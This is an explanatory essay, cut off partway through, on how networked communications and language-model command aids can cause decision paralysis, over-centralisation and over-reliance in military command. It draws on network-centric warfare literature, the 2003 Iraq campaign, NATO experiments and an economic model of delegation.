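# Decision paralysis, over-centralisation and over-reliance on technology in AI-enabled military command

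## Command, control and the promise of networked forces

Decision paralysis, over-centralisation and over-reliance on technology are three ways a military command system can fail even when its soldiers and weapons are sound. Critics have warned of them since the 1990s, when the United States and its allies began to link sensors, headquarters and weapons in data networks. The same warnings now apply to software that uses large language models to summarise reports and propose plans to commanders.

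Command and control is the authority a commander exercises over forces, together with the people, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures used to direct them. The U.S. joint definition, given in the glossary entry *Command and Control* from NIST, the American standards institute, has the same two parts. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a U.S. Army Research Laboratory paper, distinguishes command, which is deciding and ordering, from control, which is the monitoring and steering that goes with it.

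A commander holds authority and is responsible for the result. The staff are the officers and soldiers who gather information for the commander, work out options and write orders. They are usually organised into sections for intelligence, operations, artillery and supply. A headquarters is wherever the commander and staff work, whether in a building or in a few vehicles under camouflage nets.

### From a report to an order

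Suppose an infantry company's small drone films six armoured vehicles near a bridge. The operator radios the sighting to battalion headquarters, some kilometres back, where a duty officer logs it and plots it on the map. The intelligence section compares it with other reports to judge whether the vehicles are the enemy's and whether they are alone. The operations and artillery officers then work out what the battalion could do, such as shelling the vehicles or sending another company to block the road. Each of these options is a course of action, a possible plan that staff prepare for a commander to choose, change or reject. The commander picks one, and the staff turn it into an order and radio it to the guns or the company. Somebody reports what happened, and the process starts again.

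*Network Centric Warfare*, a 1999 book by Alberts, Garstka and Stein from a Pentagon research programme, divides hitting a target into five steps: detecting the target, identifying it, deciding to engage, conveying the decision to a weapon, and aiming and firing. All five must fit within the time available. If vehicles will be across a bridge in twelve minutes and identifying them takes nine, three minutes remain for everything else. Larger operations take much longer. The U.S. Army's formal planning procedure has seven steps between receiving a mission and issuing orders, and McDowell and colleagues call current practice linear and time-consuming.

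Each layer of command adds to the delay, because reports going up and orders going down must pass through it. Alberts and colleagues cite an old rule of thumb that one person can manage five subordinates, plus or minus two. If everyone directs five others, it takes five levels below the top commander to reach about 3,100 people. If everyone directs ten, four levels reach 10,000. Anything that lets a commander handle more subordinates could therefore make the organisation flatter and quicker.

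Armies can also save time by changing who makes a decision. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes this choice in terms of decision rights, meaning the recognised authority to make a particular decision. Real armies mix centralised systems, in which a few people hold these rights, with decentralised ones, in which the rights are spread more widely.

Mission command is the best-known decentralised method. The commander gives subordinates the aim and the limits and leaves the method to them. In the example, the battalion commander might have told subordinates that morning to keep the enemy on the far bank until dark and leave the bridge standing. The company commander who sees the vehicles could then act without asking. The official American wording, in the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, is an approach that "empowers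 subordinate decision making and decentralizes execution appropriate to the situation". McDowell and colleagues trace the practice to the nineteenth century, when armies outgrew their means of communication and the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke trained officers to predict one another's actions without exchanging messages. The Lightning Press' *Mission command*, a publisher's digest of the doctrine, gives a second reason for the practice, which is that no one person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, or could keep up with the number of them.

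NATO has adopted mission command as its overall philosophy, but it is less clear how far armies practise it. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the U.S. Army's training and doctrine command, conceded in the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere" because their experience in their units differed from what the doctrine promised.

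Mission command matters most when communications are jammed, intermittent, slow or cut. Military texts call these conditions DDIL, for denied, degraded, intermittent and limited. A company that knows the aim can keep fighting through an hour of jamming instead of waiting for permission for each move.

### The network-centric thesis

In the 1990s a group of American officers and defence officials argued that cheap computing and fast data links would change this. *Network Centric Warfare* (Cebrowski and Garstka, 1998), an article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, brought the idea to a wide military readership. Arthur Cebrowski was a vice admiral and, later that year, president of the Naval War College. GCN (1998), a trade paper on government computing, credited him with coining the term. John Garstka then wrote a fuller statement of the idea with David Alberts and Frederick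 Stein.

Network-centric warfare is the doctrine that linking sensors, commanders and weapons turns an information advantage into fighting power. Its supporters contrast it with "platform-centric" warfare, in which each ship, tank or aircraft fights mainly with what its own crew can see. They argue that networking improves information sharing, which gives everyone a better and more similar picture of events. Units can then coordinate themselves and commanders can decide faster, so the force as a whole achieves more. The Defense Department set out this argument for Congress in 2001, and AFCEA, an association for military communications, summarised it. Each step is a separate factual claim, and the steps rest on different kinds of evidence.

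The argument for sharing information is the simplest. Alberts and colleagues imagine a planner who needs one crucial piece of information, which any given organisation has a 5 per cent chance of holding. With access to *n* organisations, the chance that at least one of them holds it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 23 per cent for five sources, 40 per cent for ten and 72 per cent for twenty-five. The calculation assumes that the sources are independent. It also gives only the chance that the item is somewhere on the network, and the planner must still find it in time among everything else that twenty-five organisations send.

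The better evidence comes from air combat. A fighter pilot working alone can shoot only at targets the aircraft's own sensors have located and identified, which are often fewer than the missile could reach. A controller in a radar aircraft may see more but has to describe it by voice, and pilots lose track when many aircraft are close together. A data link shows the positions of friend and foe, and the state of each engagement, on the pilot's display. When the U.S. Air Force compared F-15Cs flying with and without such links, Alberts and colleagues report, the kill ratio (enemy aircraft shot down for each one lost) more than doubled with the links. But air combat is about the most favourable case for this technology, because the objects are few, move in open sky and are visible to radar, while infantry in a town are harder to track and display.

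The next claim is that networking makes command faster. The book defines speed of command as the time it takes to recognise a situation, weigh the options, choose one and turn it into orders. Smith (2001), in *Network-centric Warfare*, restates Cebrowski's comparison of this process to a staircase. In traditional operations, units wait on the flat stretches while headquarters gather information and coordinate, then act on the steep ones. This waiting wastes fighting power, and a well-informed force could avoid most of it. Alberts and colleagues give the Taiwan Strait crisis of the mid-1990s as an example. Vice Admiral Clemins and his subordinates used e-mail, shared graphics and video conferences to plan the movements of two aircraft carrier groups, which cut their planning time from days to hours.

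Smith, a retired navy captain who broadly favoured the idea, pointed out that much of the cycle has nothing to do with information. Crews must still fuel and arm aircraft, and a carrier can sail only so fast. He described a 1997 demonstration in which the carrier *Nimitz* increased its sorties fourfold over four days. The ship had only a rudimentary network. It also had extra pilots and a new flight-deck routine, and it left air defence to other ships, so the network deserves at most part of the credit.

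The boldest claim is that units can coordinate themselves, so that a task needs few orders from above. The book calls this self-synchronisation and says it requires two or more linked units, a shared picture, and rules about what each unit should do in a given situation. Its main example is Fleet Battle Experiment Delta, held off Korea in October 1998, which tested how to stop hundreds of small boats carrying North Korean special forces. Helicopters, patrol planes, gunships and strike aircraft from different services worked from one common picture. By the book's account, the number of boats that got through fell by a factor of ten, and the job took half the time. The experiment mixed real and simulated forces, so it shows what the arrangement could do in an exercise. Cebrowski told GCN that complex operations work best from the bottom up, although commanders tend to direct them from the top.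 Later wars tested whether networks did push decisions downward.

The book relies heavily on U.S. Army experiments with digital equipment for the last step of its argument, that better command leads to better results. The time a division needed to develop a plan fell from 72 hours to 12, and the time to answer a call for artillery fire fell from three minutes to half a minute. In the Army's Division XXI experiment, a smaller force killed more than twice as many of the enemy in half the time. The planning times are more persuasive than the casualty figures, because a staff does much the same work in an exercise as at war, whereas casualties in an exercise depend on how the organisers model the enemy.

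Critics objected early to the thesis's other source of evidence, the success of companies that had reorganised around information technology. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, a reply to the 1998 article, the Marine colonel Hammes attacked the use of business studies to support claims about dominance in war. Alberts and colleagues conceded that business is not warfare and said they took hypotheses from business to test by experiment. That answer is fair but incomplete, because companies do not have to operate while competitors jam their communications, as armed forces may have to in war.

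The book is more cautious than its reputation suggests. It warns that connecting everything without also changing training, organisation and doctrine could make a force worse. It says that closer links are not always better, and that speed can be irrelevant or harmful in some situations. It also says that nobody knows whether a networked force would be less vulnerable.

The Pentagon later widened network-centric warfare to "network-centric operations", to include peacekeeping and other tasks short of war. Cebrowski, by then director of the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, restated the case in the office's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare* (2005), calling recent progress in Afghanistan and Iraq "most encouraging". Britain pursued a more modest version, Network Enabled Capability, with the slogan of the right information at the right time "and not too much". The idea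 continues in the current American programme, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect the sensors and weapons of every service across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

Language models are used at the point where this information reaches a person. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and summarise or draft documents in ordinary language. A command aid is software built on such a model that summarises information for a commander or proposes courses of action.

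### Three ways to fail

Decision paralysis is a failure to decide in time because information is missing, excessive or contradictory. Over-centralisation occurs when a higher headquarters takes decisions that people closer to events could take better or sooner. Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its reliability justifies, or losing the ability to work without it.

The vehicles at the bridge show how the three problems differ. If the battalion commander waits for a second drone to confirm the sighting and the vehicles cross in the meantime, the problem is paralysis. If a general two levels up watches the drone's video and tells the company what to do, the problem is over-centralisation. The decision may come quickly, but the general cannot see the minefield that the company commander walked past an hour ago. If the network goes down and nobody at battalion has kept a paper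 map or can work out an artillery mission by hand, the battalion has relied too much on technology, and the commander may know what to do but be unable to do it.

Alberts and colleagues describe a case of over-centralisation that involved neither indecision nor equipment failure. The U.S. Navy's F-14 fighter entered service in 1972 with a radar that often gave the crew a better picture than the controllers on the ships had. For six years the navy kept directing F-14s by the rules for the older F-4. In a 1978 exercise, F-14 crews were tracking Australian bombers on their way to attack the fleet when a controller on a ship sent them towards targets that did not exist. The navy then adopted "command by negation", under which crews engage as they see fit unless a commander objects. The new rule required no new hardware because it changed only who held the decision right.

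Decision paralysis, over-centralisation and over-reliance on technology are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one can worsen another. Another sensor may help a commander who lacks information but will hinder one who already has too much. A better link to headquarters can help a unit resolve doubtful cases quickly, but it also lets headquarters interfere in clear ones. Cutting the link ends that interference but exposes whatever the unit can no longer do alone. One problem can also lead to another. A company commander who has spent a year asking permission over a reliable radio may keep waiting for an answer when the radio fails.

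## How missing or excessive information delays decisions

The simplest cause of decision paralysis is a missing report or answer that the commander keeps waiting for. Commanders can also stall when communications are working. A battalion headquarters may receive so many reports that nobody reads the important one in time, or the reports may conflict. For example, a drone operator may count six armoured vehicles at a bridge while a patrol on the near bank sees only lorries, so the intelligence section asks both to look again.

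Missing, excessive and contradictory information can each delay a decision, but they need different remedies. Another sensor can fill a gap in information, but it adds to an overload, and it resolves a contradiction only if the commander has some reason to trust the new report over the old ones. These delays look alike from outside because the headquarters issues no order in any of them, so people are tempted to ask for more information whatever the cause.

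### The search for certainty

*Command in War* (1985), by the military historian Martin van Creveld, runs from Napoleon at Jena to the Americans in Vietnam and suggests why commanders keep asking for more information. It treats command as a search for certainty about the enemy, the surroundings and one's own troops. Van Creveld argued that this search can use up the time and attention it was meant to save.

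Gathering more information delays a decision because somebody has to collect, send and read each report and compare it with the others. Meanwhile the enemy moves and the picture goes out of date, so commanders need new reports. The work of comparing reports also grows faster than their number. Five reports make 10 pairs that might contradict each other, and twenty make 190.

Van Creveld concluded that command has usually improved less through more advanced technology than through ways of working within the limits of existing technology. Mission command is one such way, since it reduces how much anyone needs to know before acting. British doctrine similarly asks for a system of command "able to function despite uncertainty, disorder and adversity". Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) quote that line with approval in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, but think that forces now constantly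 try to attain certainty before they commit troops.

Several serving officers have questioned whether more information helps commanders. McMaster (2003), in *Crack in the Foundation*, a research paper he finished during the invasion of Iraq, attacked the assumption that information technology would lift the fog of war and give American forces near certainty. Dubaz (2016), an army captain, criticised effects-based operations, a planning method that analysed the enemy as a system in order to overwhelm and paralyse him. He argued that it paralysed its own users with "mostly disordered information". The Marine Corps Association's *Chasing the Dragon* opens with a commander of an earlier age who can see his opponent's standard and messengers and feels better informed than most commanders do today. These arguments draw on experience and history, and none includes an estimate of the delay.

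One reasonable reply is that machines can take over the reading. McGiffin (2024), in *Mission (Command) Complete*, agrees that passing information between people takes time and so limits how soon anyone can decide, but he expects software to speed up both the passing and the analysis. If a program can sort twenty reports as quickly as a clerk reads one, van Creveld's argument is much weaker when the problem is too much information, though just as strong when the crucial report has not arrived or two credible sources disagree.

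### When waiting pays

Waiting for information is often sensible, and an invented example shows when. Suppose a commander has a 0.65 probability of choosing correctly now, and 0.85 after reading a certain report. The opportunity to act survives each hour of waiting with probability 0.9. If it survives, the report arrives in that hour with probability *q*, which represents network quality. If the report doesn't arrive, the commander faces the same choice again an hour later.

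Let *V* be the value of waiting for the report, meaning the chance that a commander who waits ends up acting both in time and correctly. Then

V = 0.9 × [0.85q + (1 − q)V]

The first term in the brackets covers the case in which the report arrives, and the second the case in which the commander is back at the start. Collecting the terms in *V* gives

V = 0.765q / (1 − 0.9(1 − q))

Waiting pays if *V* is greater than 0.65, which happens when *q* is above about 0.36.

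| Chance of the report each hour (q) | Average time until the report | Chance that the opportunity lasts until then | Value of waiting (V) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 hours | 0.89 | 0.76 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 0.82 | 0.70 | Wait |
| 0.36 | 2.8 hours | 0.76 | 0.65 | Either |
| 0.2 | 5 hours | 0.64 | 0.55 | Act now |

A commander who has spent a year on a network with *q* at 0.9 has learned, correctly, that waiting improves the chance of success. If jamming then cuts *q* to 0.2, waiting gives a 0.55 chance of success, compared with 0.65 for acting at once, even though neither the commander's judgement nor the enemy has changed. Always acting at once would do about as much harm, because on the good network it lowers the chance from 0.76 to 0.65. Simply training officers to be bold would therefore be a mistake.

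In practice, the hard part is knowing *q*. A commander cannot see the state of the network directly, but silence is evidence about it. Suppose the commander starts out 90 per cent sure that the link is good (*q* of 0.9) and gives a 10 per cent chance to its being bad (*q* of 0.2). An hour without a report is much more likely on a bad link, so after one silent hour the commander's confidence that the link is good should fall to 53 per cent. The chance of a report in the next hour is then 0.57, which still justifies waiting. After a second silent hour, confidence should fall to 12 per cent and the chance of a report to 0.29, which is too low to justify waiting. Someone can do this arithmetic in advance and turn it into a rule, such as waiting two hours for headquarters before acting.

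The same formula covers overload if *q* is the chance that the staff find the report among all the others in a given hour. A perfect link to an overloaded headquarters is then no better than a bad link. Contradiction affects the 0.85, the chance that the commander is right after reading the report, because a report that conflicts with what the commander already has may improve the decision only slightly. Even with *q* at 0.9, the report is worth waiting for only if it makes the commander right at least 73 per cent of the time.

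The example treats every mistake as equally bad, but shelling a column of refugees is far worse than missing a chance to shell armoured vehicles. Where a wrong decision would kill civilians, the case for waiting is much stronger than the example's numbers imply. The example also leaves out what a commander can do while waiting, such as moving guns into range and getting companies ready to march.

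### Iraq, 2003

During the American invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, *q* collapsed for forward units. MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004) drew on a study by the RAND think tank that was then largely classified. Commanders in Qatar and Kuwait had 42 times the bandwidth of their counterparts in the 1991 Gulf War. But forward units depended for images and other bulky data on microwave relays, which the army had planned for a war in Europe. The relays worked only while stationary and within sight of one another, and the convoys outran them.

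In a few places this came close to paralysis. RAND learned of three cases in which the enemy attacked American vehicles that had stopped to receive intelligence about the enemy's position. A brigade intelligence officer described a routine of driving for some hours, halting, raising the antenna and trying to download whatever was available. Software faults and a shortage of bandwidth then locked up the computers for ten to twelve hours at a time. The division as a whole still advanced quickly on Baghdad.

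Many crews turned the system off because they could not wait, according to Walter Perry, one of the RAND researchers. In terms of the example, they had noticed that *q* was low. The marines, advancing on a separate front, had similar trouble. The First Marine Division reached Baghdad even though, according to the marines' own review of the campaign, it could not get fresh aerial photographs at any point in the war and found the enemy by running into them.

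Perry called this pattern a "digital divide". Headquarters at division level and above had an adequate view of the battle, while front-line commanders all told RAND that theirs was terrible. (RAND's public account of the campaign, *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM Decisive War, Elusive Peace* (Perry, Marquis and colleagues, 2015), appeared nine years after its completion.) A headquarters with the better view could not always use it. According to the 3rd Infantry Division's after-action report, as carried by StrategyPage, the division's main command post at times had difficulty following and influencing the fight because the communications network was so limited. The brigades did better with smaller command posts that could move with the troops.

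The fullest account of a single decision concerns a bridge over the Euphrates, about 30 kilometres south-west of Baghdad, which the Americans called Objective Peach. Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's tank battalion had to capture it so that the rest of the division could cross. Marcone told MIT Technology Review that nobody could tell him what was defending the bridge. His force took it on 2 April. The only warning he then received was of a single Iraqi brigade moving south from Baghdad airport. Three brigades came that night, with 25 to 30 tanks, 70 to 80 armoured personnel carriers and between 5,000 and 10,000 soldiers. Marcone had about 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 Bradley fighting vehicles. The Americans won easily, which the magazine attributed to training, firepower, equipment, air support and Iraqi incompetence.

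*Network Centric Warfare Case Study* (Tisserand, 2003) describes the same battle as a success for the network. In this account, Marcone expected another brigade to pass through his position about four hours after he took the bridge, so he set out only to secure the crossing for it. Nobody told him when the brigade changed its route, got stuck and turned back, but he saw its movements on Blue Force Tracker, a satellite system in his tank that displayed the positions of friendly vehicles on a map. He guessed that the brigade had met an obstacle, worked out the distances and concluded that it would not arrive before morning. He then prepared to defend the bridge and sent his companies as far as five kilometres out. The Americans held the bridge by 4.30 p.m. and had two battalions defending it by 6.15. The Iraqi attacks began at about 8 p.m.

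*Command in the Twenty-First Century* quotes the Duke of Wellington's phrase for this kind of deduction, "guessing what was at the other side of the hill". In this case, Marcone had to guess about his own forces.

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. MIT Technology Review focused mostly on how little Marcone learned about the enemy from the network, while Tisserand focused mostly on the information it gave him about friendly troops, which was enough. Both mention the warning about the brigade from the airport. The magazine uses it to show how little Marcone knew, while Tisserand quotes Marcone calling it "the best intelligence that I received during the war", and both descriptions may well be right. The accounts differ on timing, since the magazine has Marcone facing the three brigades at 3 a.m. and Tisserand has the fighting start seven hours earlier. Both rely heavily on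 Marcone's recollections. Tisserand's sponsor was also the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, whose goals included introducing network-centric warfare.

Marcone did not wait for a full picture in either account. In Tisserand's, he changed his plan within two hours because of symbols on a map, without any explanation. The symbols needed very little bandwidth, which is partly why they got through when images did not. The same system carried short text messages, and Owen Cote of MIT told the magazine that these became the main way to control units that had outrun all other communications. A low-bandwidth link that works every hour may do more to prevent paralysis than a high-bandwidth one that works twice a day.

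Headquarters in Qatar and Kuwait had the opposite problem. Some airborne sensors sent them more data than the staff could process, and at some points they stopped accepting the feeds. The magazine does not connect this overload with any particular late decision, but it may have contributed to the lack of information reaching units further forward. Marcone suspected that someone above him had known what was coming. A staff that cannot get through its own data will struggle to pick out what one battalion needs, even before it has to find a working link to send it.

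The army's supply system gave officers contradictory information. Tisserand writes that loads left the United States with radio tags listing their contents, but soldiers in the theatre often repacked the loads without rewriting the tags, so a tag might describe goods meant for a different unit. Shipping lists were often missing or wrong, and chalk marks on the containers sometimes referred to an earlier load. A supply officer could have a tag, a list and a chalk mark that all disagreed, and had to look inside the container to find out what it held. Then sandstorms and enemy attacks put all thirteen of the corps's tag readers out of action within two weeks. The logisticians largely abandoned the tags and sent people back to the distribution centre in Kuwait to find critical items and escort them forward.

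The 3rd Infantry Division's own supply command had even less information, and knew little or nothing about what supplies the fighting units had left. It had received 19 of the 384 tracking and messaging devices it was entitled to, which it placed with its forward support battalions and on the most important convoys. The work over those weeks was hard and inefficient, but people kept making decisions, and by the end of March the corps had enough supplies in place for the final attack on Baghdad.

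Iraq is therefore decent evidence that good units can fight on when their data links fail, but weaker evidence about what would happen against a stronger opponent. Cote thought the Americans could have suffered badly for their ignorance if the Iraqis had been more capable. In the example above, if heavy armour against a weak enemy makes acting at once the right choice 80 per cent of the time instead of 65, waiting is never worthwhile, because even a report certain to come within the hour is worth only 0.765, compared with 0.80 for acting at once. Crews in that position lose little by switching off the computer. Against an enemy who punishes mistakes, the same crews would have more reason to wait for the download, but halting to wait would also be more dangerous.

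More information also sped up some decisions in the campaign. During the sandstorm of 25 to 28 March, an American radar aircraft detected a Republican Guard unit moving near U.S. troops, and bombers attacked it with satellite-guided bombs. Cebrowski told MIT Technology Review that more than half of the air sorties took off without a target and received one in flight, whereas pilots in earlier wars had attacked hours after a target was identified. Tisserand's study, which used interviews and a survey of 539 officers, found that many commanders stopped waiting for their staffs to develop several courses of action. They talked to one another, chose a course of action themselves and told their staffs to plan it. Much of this evidence consists of officers' recollections and opinions of equipment they liked, but it counts against any general claim that networks slow commanders down.

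John Arquilla of the Naval Postgraduate School gave the magazine an example from Afghanistan in late 2001. An air force pilot saw flashing lights in the mountains and radioed the soldier who ran the special forces' web page. The soldier passed the message to the teams in the area, and one went to look and found a convoy of Taliban trucks. The team called for any bomber within range, and an aircraft struck the convoy within minutes. This is a single anecdote from an advocate of networked war, but it suggests why the network helped there and hindered elsewhere. In this case, each person who received the information could act on it without sending it up a chain of command and waiting.

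### Experiments on command teams

Experiments can in principle separate the effect of the links from the effect of the enemy, which the Iraq accounts cannot do. Much of this research has used ELICIT, a computer game in which a small group has to discover the who, what, where and when of a future terrorist attack. Players receive different pieces of the answer over time, and nobody can solve the problem without sharing.

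*N2C2M2 Validation using abELICIT* (Manso, 2012) summarises two sets of trials with human players. The first set, at Boston University and the Naval Postgraduate School, compared 13 runs using a hierarchy with 13 using an "edge" organisation, in which information, contacts and decision rights spread widely through the group. The edge groups were faster and more accurate, and they shared more. The second set had 18 valid runs and compared five ways of organising a group, from the least networked to the edge. This time the edge groups came second in both accuracy and speed, behind "collaborative" groups that were slightly less networked. The edge groups also used more effort than any other kind.

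People who receive everything may also have to read everything, which would explain the extra effort, though there could be other reasons for it. The eighteen runs were spread across five arrangements, an average of fewer than four each, so the exact order of the arrangements means little. Manso also acknowledges that the game is limited, with a fixed problem, a known solution and no vehicles, weapons or consequences. The trials varied how the group was organised but not its links, so they cannot show whether people who are used to a good link wait too long when it fails.

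Bernier, Chan and colleagues (2013) studied failing links directly in *Coping with Degraded or Denied Environments in the C2 Approach Space*, as part of a NATO research group. They combined six simulation experiments, including a version of ELICIT with software agents as players. Each experiment tested two to five of the same command arrangements under up to 100 sets of circumstances, such as a slow network combined with low trust. An "agility score" measured the proportion of those circumstances in which the simulated force succeeded. The researchers expected that more networked forces would keep closer to their intended way of working when communications failed, and that forces that did so would succeed more often.

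NATO's *SAS-085 Final Report on C2 Agility* says that evidence from simulations and retrospective case studies substantially validated the group's model of how forces cope with changed circumstances. A successor group at NATO described the result more modestly, as showing "potential and possible advantages". Its practical lesson was that a way of commanding can stop being appropriate during an operation, so a force needs to be able to switch to another. The more modest wording seems right, because a simulated force fails only in ways its designers have thought of, and because David Alberts, who helped to write *Network Centric Warfare*, is one of Bernier's co-authors.

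In the NATO simulations, a damaged network changed who received information and who could talk to whom, but not who held the decision rights, because the designers treated those as a matter of policy. Bernier and colleagues warn that this can leave a force with rules that no longer suit its situation. For example, a company that needs permission to fire but can no longer ask for it must either wait or disobey, unless someone has told it in advance what to do when the link fails.

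Software agents are a poor way to study how people behave when a headquarters loses its network link, since an agent does what its designer specifies and hasn't come to depend on the network after a year of reliable service. The U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat* describes equipment that would allow a better test. At Ivy Mass, a large exercise in Colorado, specialists imposed simulated jamming on the 4th Infantry Division's new command network to find its weaknesses. Experimenters could use the same equipment to cut a headquarters' link at a chosen moment, time how long the headquarters waited before acting on its own, and compare units trained on a perfect network with units trained on a bad one.

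## How better communications draw decisions upward

A unit that waits for permission when a link fails must already have got used to asking for it, and a good link makes asking easy. Links also work in both directions, so a brigade that receives drone video to follow a company's battle can start directing it without more equipment, and only rules and the brigade commander's self-restraint prevent this.

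Distance used to keep senior commanders from making many decisions themselves. If slow communications were the main reason for adopting mission command, better links remove that reason. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes a prediction from the 1990s that mission command "will have died with the last non-digital company command".

Senior officers used new communications links to intervene in operations long before there were drones. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009), an essay drawing on interviews with American officers, notes that generals in England telegraphed daily plans to the front during the Crimean War of the 1850s. During the 1975 attempt to rescue the American cargo ship *Mayaguez*, the commander on the scene received so many orders and so much advice from Washington that he eventually turned the radios off.

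### Why superiors step in

Singer's essay opens with a four-star general who spent two hours watching video from a Predator drone. He saw two insurgent leaders enter a compound and armed men come and go, satisfied himself that the compound was a legitimate target, ordered the strike and chose the size of the bomb. He told the story with pride. His reasoning was sensible enough, since he would have to answer for any civilian deaths and wanted to be sure the strike went as he intended.

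Investigators can ask a general who watched an operation on live video why they did not intervene, whereas a general without the video could truthfully say that a captain had made the decision on the spot. The video makes the general answerable for the result either way, but the general gains some control over it only by intervening. A captain has a similar reason to ask first, because whoever gives permission shares the blame. Both can therefore prefer that the decision be made higher up, even when the captain would make it better.

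Superiors have a more defensible reason to centralise decisions when weapons are scarce. Suppose a brigade has six long-range missiles and three battalions that want them. With poor communications, the brigade commander might give each battalion two in the morning and let it decide how to use them. With good communications, the commander can keep all six and judge each request as it comes in. This may well be a better use of the missiles, but battalions must then consult brigade before every shot.

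Singer adds that generals have prepared for battle all their lives and often remember their years in the field as the best of their careers, so they do not want a promotion to keep them out of the fighting.

### A model of who decides

Economists have an explanation for the same pattern that does not depend on blame, scarcity or nostalgia. Garicano's *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000) treats a hierarchy as a way of dividing up knowledge. Teaching everybody to solve every problem is expensive, so people at the bottom learn to solve the common problems and pass the unusual ones to a specialist above them.

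The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the simplified version that Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, used. Each subordinate meets one problem per unit of time and settles a share *z* of them alone. The superior spends time *h* on each question about the rest. Each subordinate therefore takes up *h*(1 − *z*) of the superior's time, and the number of subordinates one superior can serve is

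n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

If time is measured in hours and a brigade commander needs six minutes to answer a question, *h* is 0.1. If company commanders settle half their problems themselves, *z* is 0.5 and *n* is 20. A better link then halves the time per question to three minutes. The brigade commander can now either serve 40 company commanders who are as independent as before, or keep the original 20 and settle all their problems for them.

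| Superior's time per question (h) | Share settled by subordinates (z) | Subordinates per superior (n) | Problems solved if the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 | Half |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 40 | Half |
| 0.05 | 0 | 20 | None |

The brigades in the top and bottom rows look equally good while the link works, because in both, one commander serves 20 subordinates and every problem gets an answer. When the link is cut, one brigade still solves half its problems, while the other solves none.

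Choosing the bottom row can also be efficient in a narrow sense. Suppose that training a company commander to settle half the problems costs as much as 4 per cent of a superior's time. With the old link, the training saves 5 per cent of a superior's time (0.1 × 0.5), so it is worth having. With the new link, it saves only 2.5 per cent, so an organisation that watches its costs will drop it. Bloom and colleagues prove more generally that subordinates settle a smaller share of problems when communication gets cheaper.

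The calculation changes if the link can fail. Under the new link, keeping the training means a net loss of 1.5 per cent of a superior's time, but each subordinate can still solve half the usual problems whenever the link is down. If solving all of one subordinate's problems is worth as much as the whole of a superior's time, the training is worth keeping once the link is down more than 3 per cent of the time. An army whose links fail for 1 per cent of the time in peacetime exercises would therefore see the training as waste. If an enemy then jammed those links for a fifth of the time, dropping the training would prove a bad mistake, but the army would find out only when the war started.

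The formula also understates the delays under a busy superior, because it assumes that questions arrive one after another with no gaps and no queue. In practice, questions come in bunches. By the standard formula for a single queue with random arrivals, if a superior takes six minutes per question and serves 10 half-independent subordinates, they wait an average of six minutes before the superior turns to their question. With 19 subordinates, the average wait is nearly two hours. An air force officer told Singer that information that could have saved lives "sat in someone's e-mail queue for six hours".

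A more serious weakness of the model is that Bloom and colleagues assume managers know everything their workers know and more. That is reasonable for a law firm, where the partner once did the junior's job on much the same documents. A general once did the captain's job too, but on different ground, and a question sent over the radio leaves out whatever the captain did not think to mention. Centralising can therefore produce worse decisions even when communications work perfectly, and the model does not account for this.

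### What happened in firms

Bloom and colleagues tested the theory on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without approval from corporate headquarters, and who really made the decisions on hiring, new products and sales. The managers did not know anyone was scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' performance. The researchers matched the answers with a commercial database of the technology at each firm.

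They treated communication technology and information technology separately. They measured communication technology by the use of intranets, the data lines that connect a firm's sites and make it easier to ask headquarters. They measured information technology by the use of enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that puts a firm's orders, stocks, deliveries and machine failures into one up-to-date system. ERP makes it easier for a plant manager to know things without asking.

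Plant managers in firms with intranets had less autonomy, by 0.188 of a standard deviation, and those in firms with ERP had more, by 0.192. If autonomy follows a bell curve, differences of that size would move a typical plant manager from the middle to about the 43rd percentile with an intranet and the 58th with ERP. Factory workers had more say over their tasks and pace of work where they had computer-aided design and manufacturing tools. The estimate for intranets was negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

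Firms might buy intranets because they already mean to centralise, so the researchers looked for influences on technology use that had nothing to do with how a firm organised itself. Firms near Walldorf, the German town where the software company SAP has its headquarters, were more likely to use ERP, and intranets were rarer where telephone companies charged a lot for data lines. Comparisons based on location and data prices showed effects in the same directions as before. However, the estimates were imprecise, and the researchers admit that location and data prices were both weaker tools for this test than they would have liked.

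The study's most persuasive finding is that intranets reduced plant managers' autonomy while ERP increased it. If links mattered mainly because they help plants coordinate with one another, intranets should have increased autonomy. If the technology mattered mainly because it helps head office watch people, ERP should have reduced autonomy too. Computers per worker, a measure that combines both kinds of technology, had no clear effect.

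Factories do not have enemies cutting their data lines, and a late reply from head office does not kill anyone there, so we can infer little about armies from the sizes of these effects. The distinction is still useful because military networks combine both kinds of technology. Drone video sent up to a general makes it easier to decide from above. The map of friendly vehicles in Marcone's tank made it easier for him to decide on his own, and he did. A network's effect on command therefore depends on who receives the information and who can use the same link to give orders.

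### Helicopters, video and maps

In Vietnam, American commanders could supervise ground combat from helicopters. In van Creveld's account of the war, a company commander in a firefight might have the battalion commander circling overhead, the brigade commander above him and the division commander higher still. Each wanted the company to switch to his radio frequency and explain what was going on, which distracted the people doing the fighting.

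An officer in a helicopter could often see things that soldiers under trees could not, and could quickly call for artillery or a medical evacuation. One such officer might have been a great help, but several caused trouble because the company commander on the ground had to answer them all. The formula for *n* leaves out this burden because it includes only the superior's time. If answering one superior's questions takes a company commander four minutes in every hour, answering four superiors takes sixteen.

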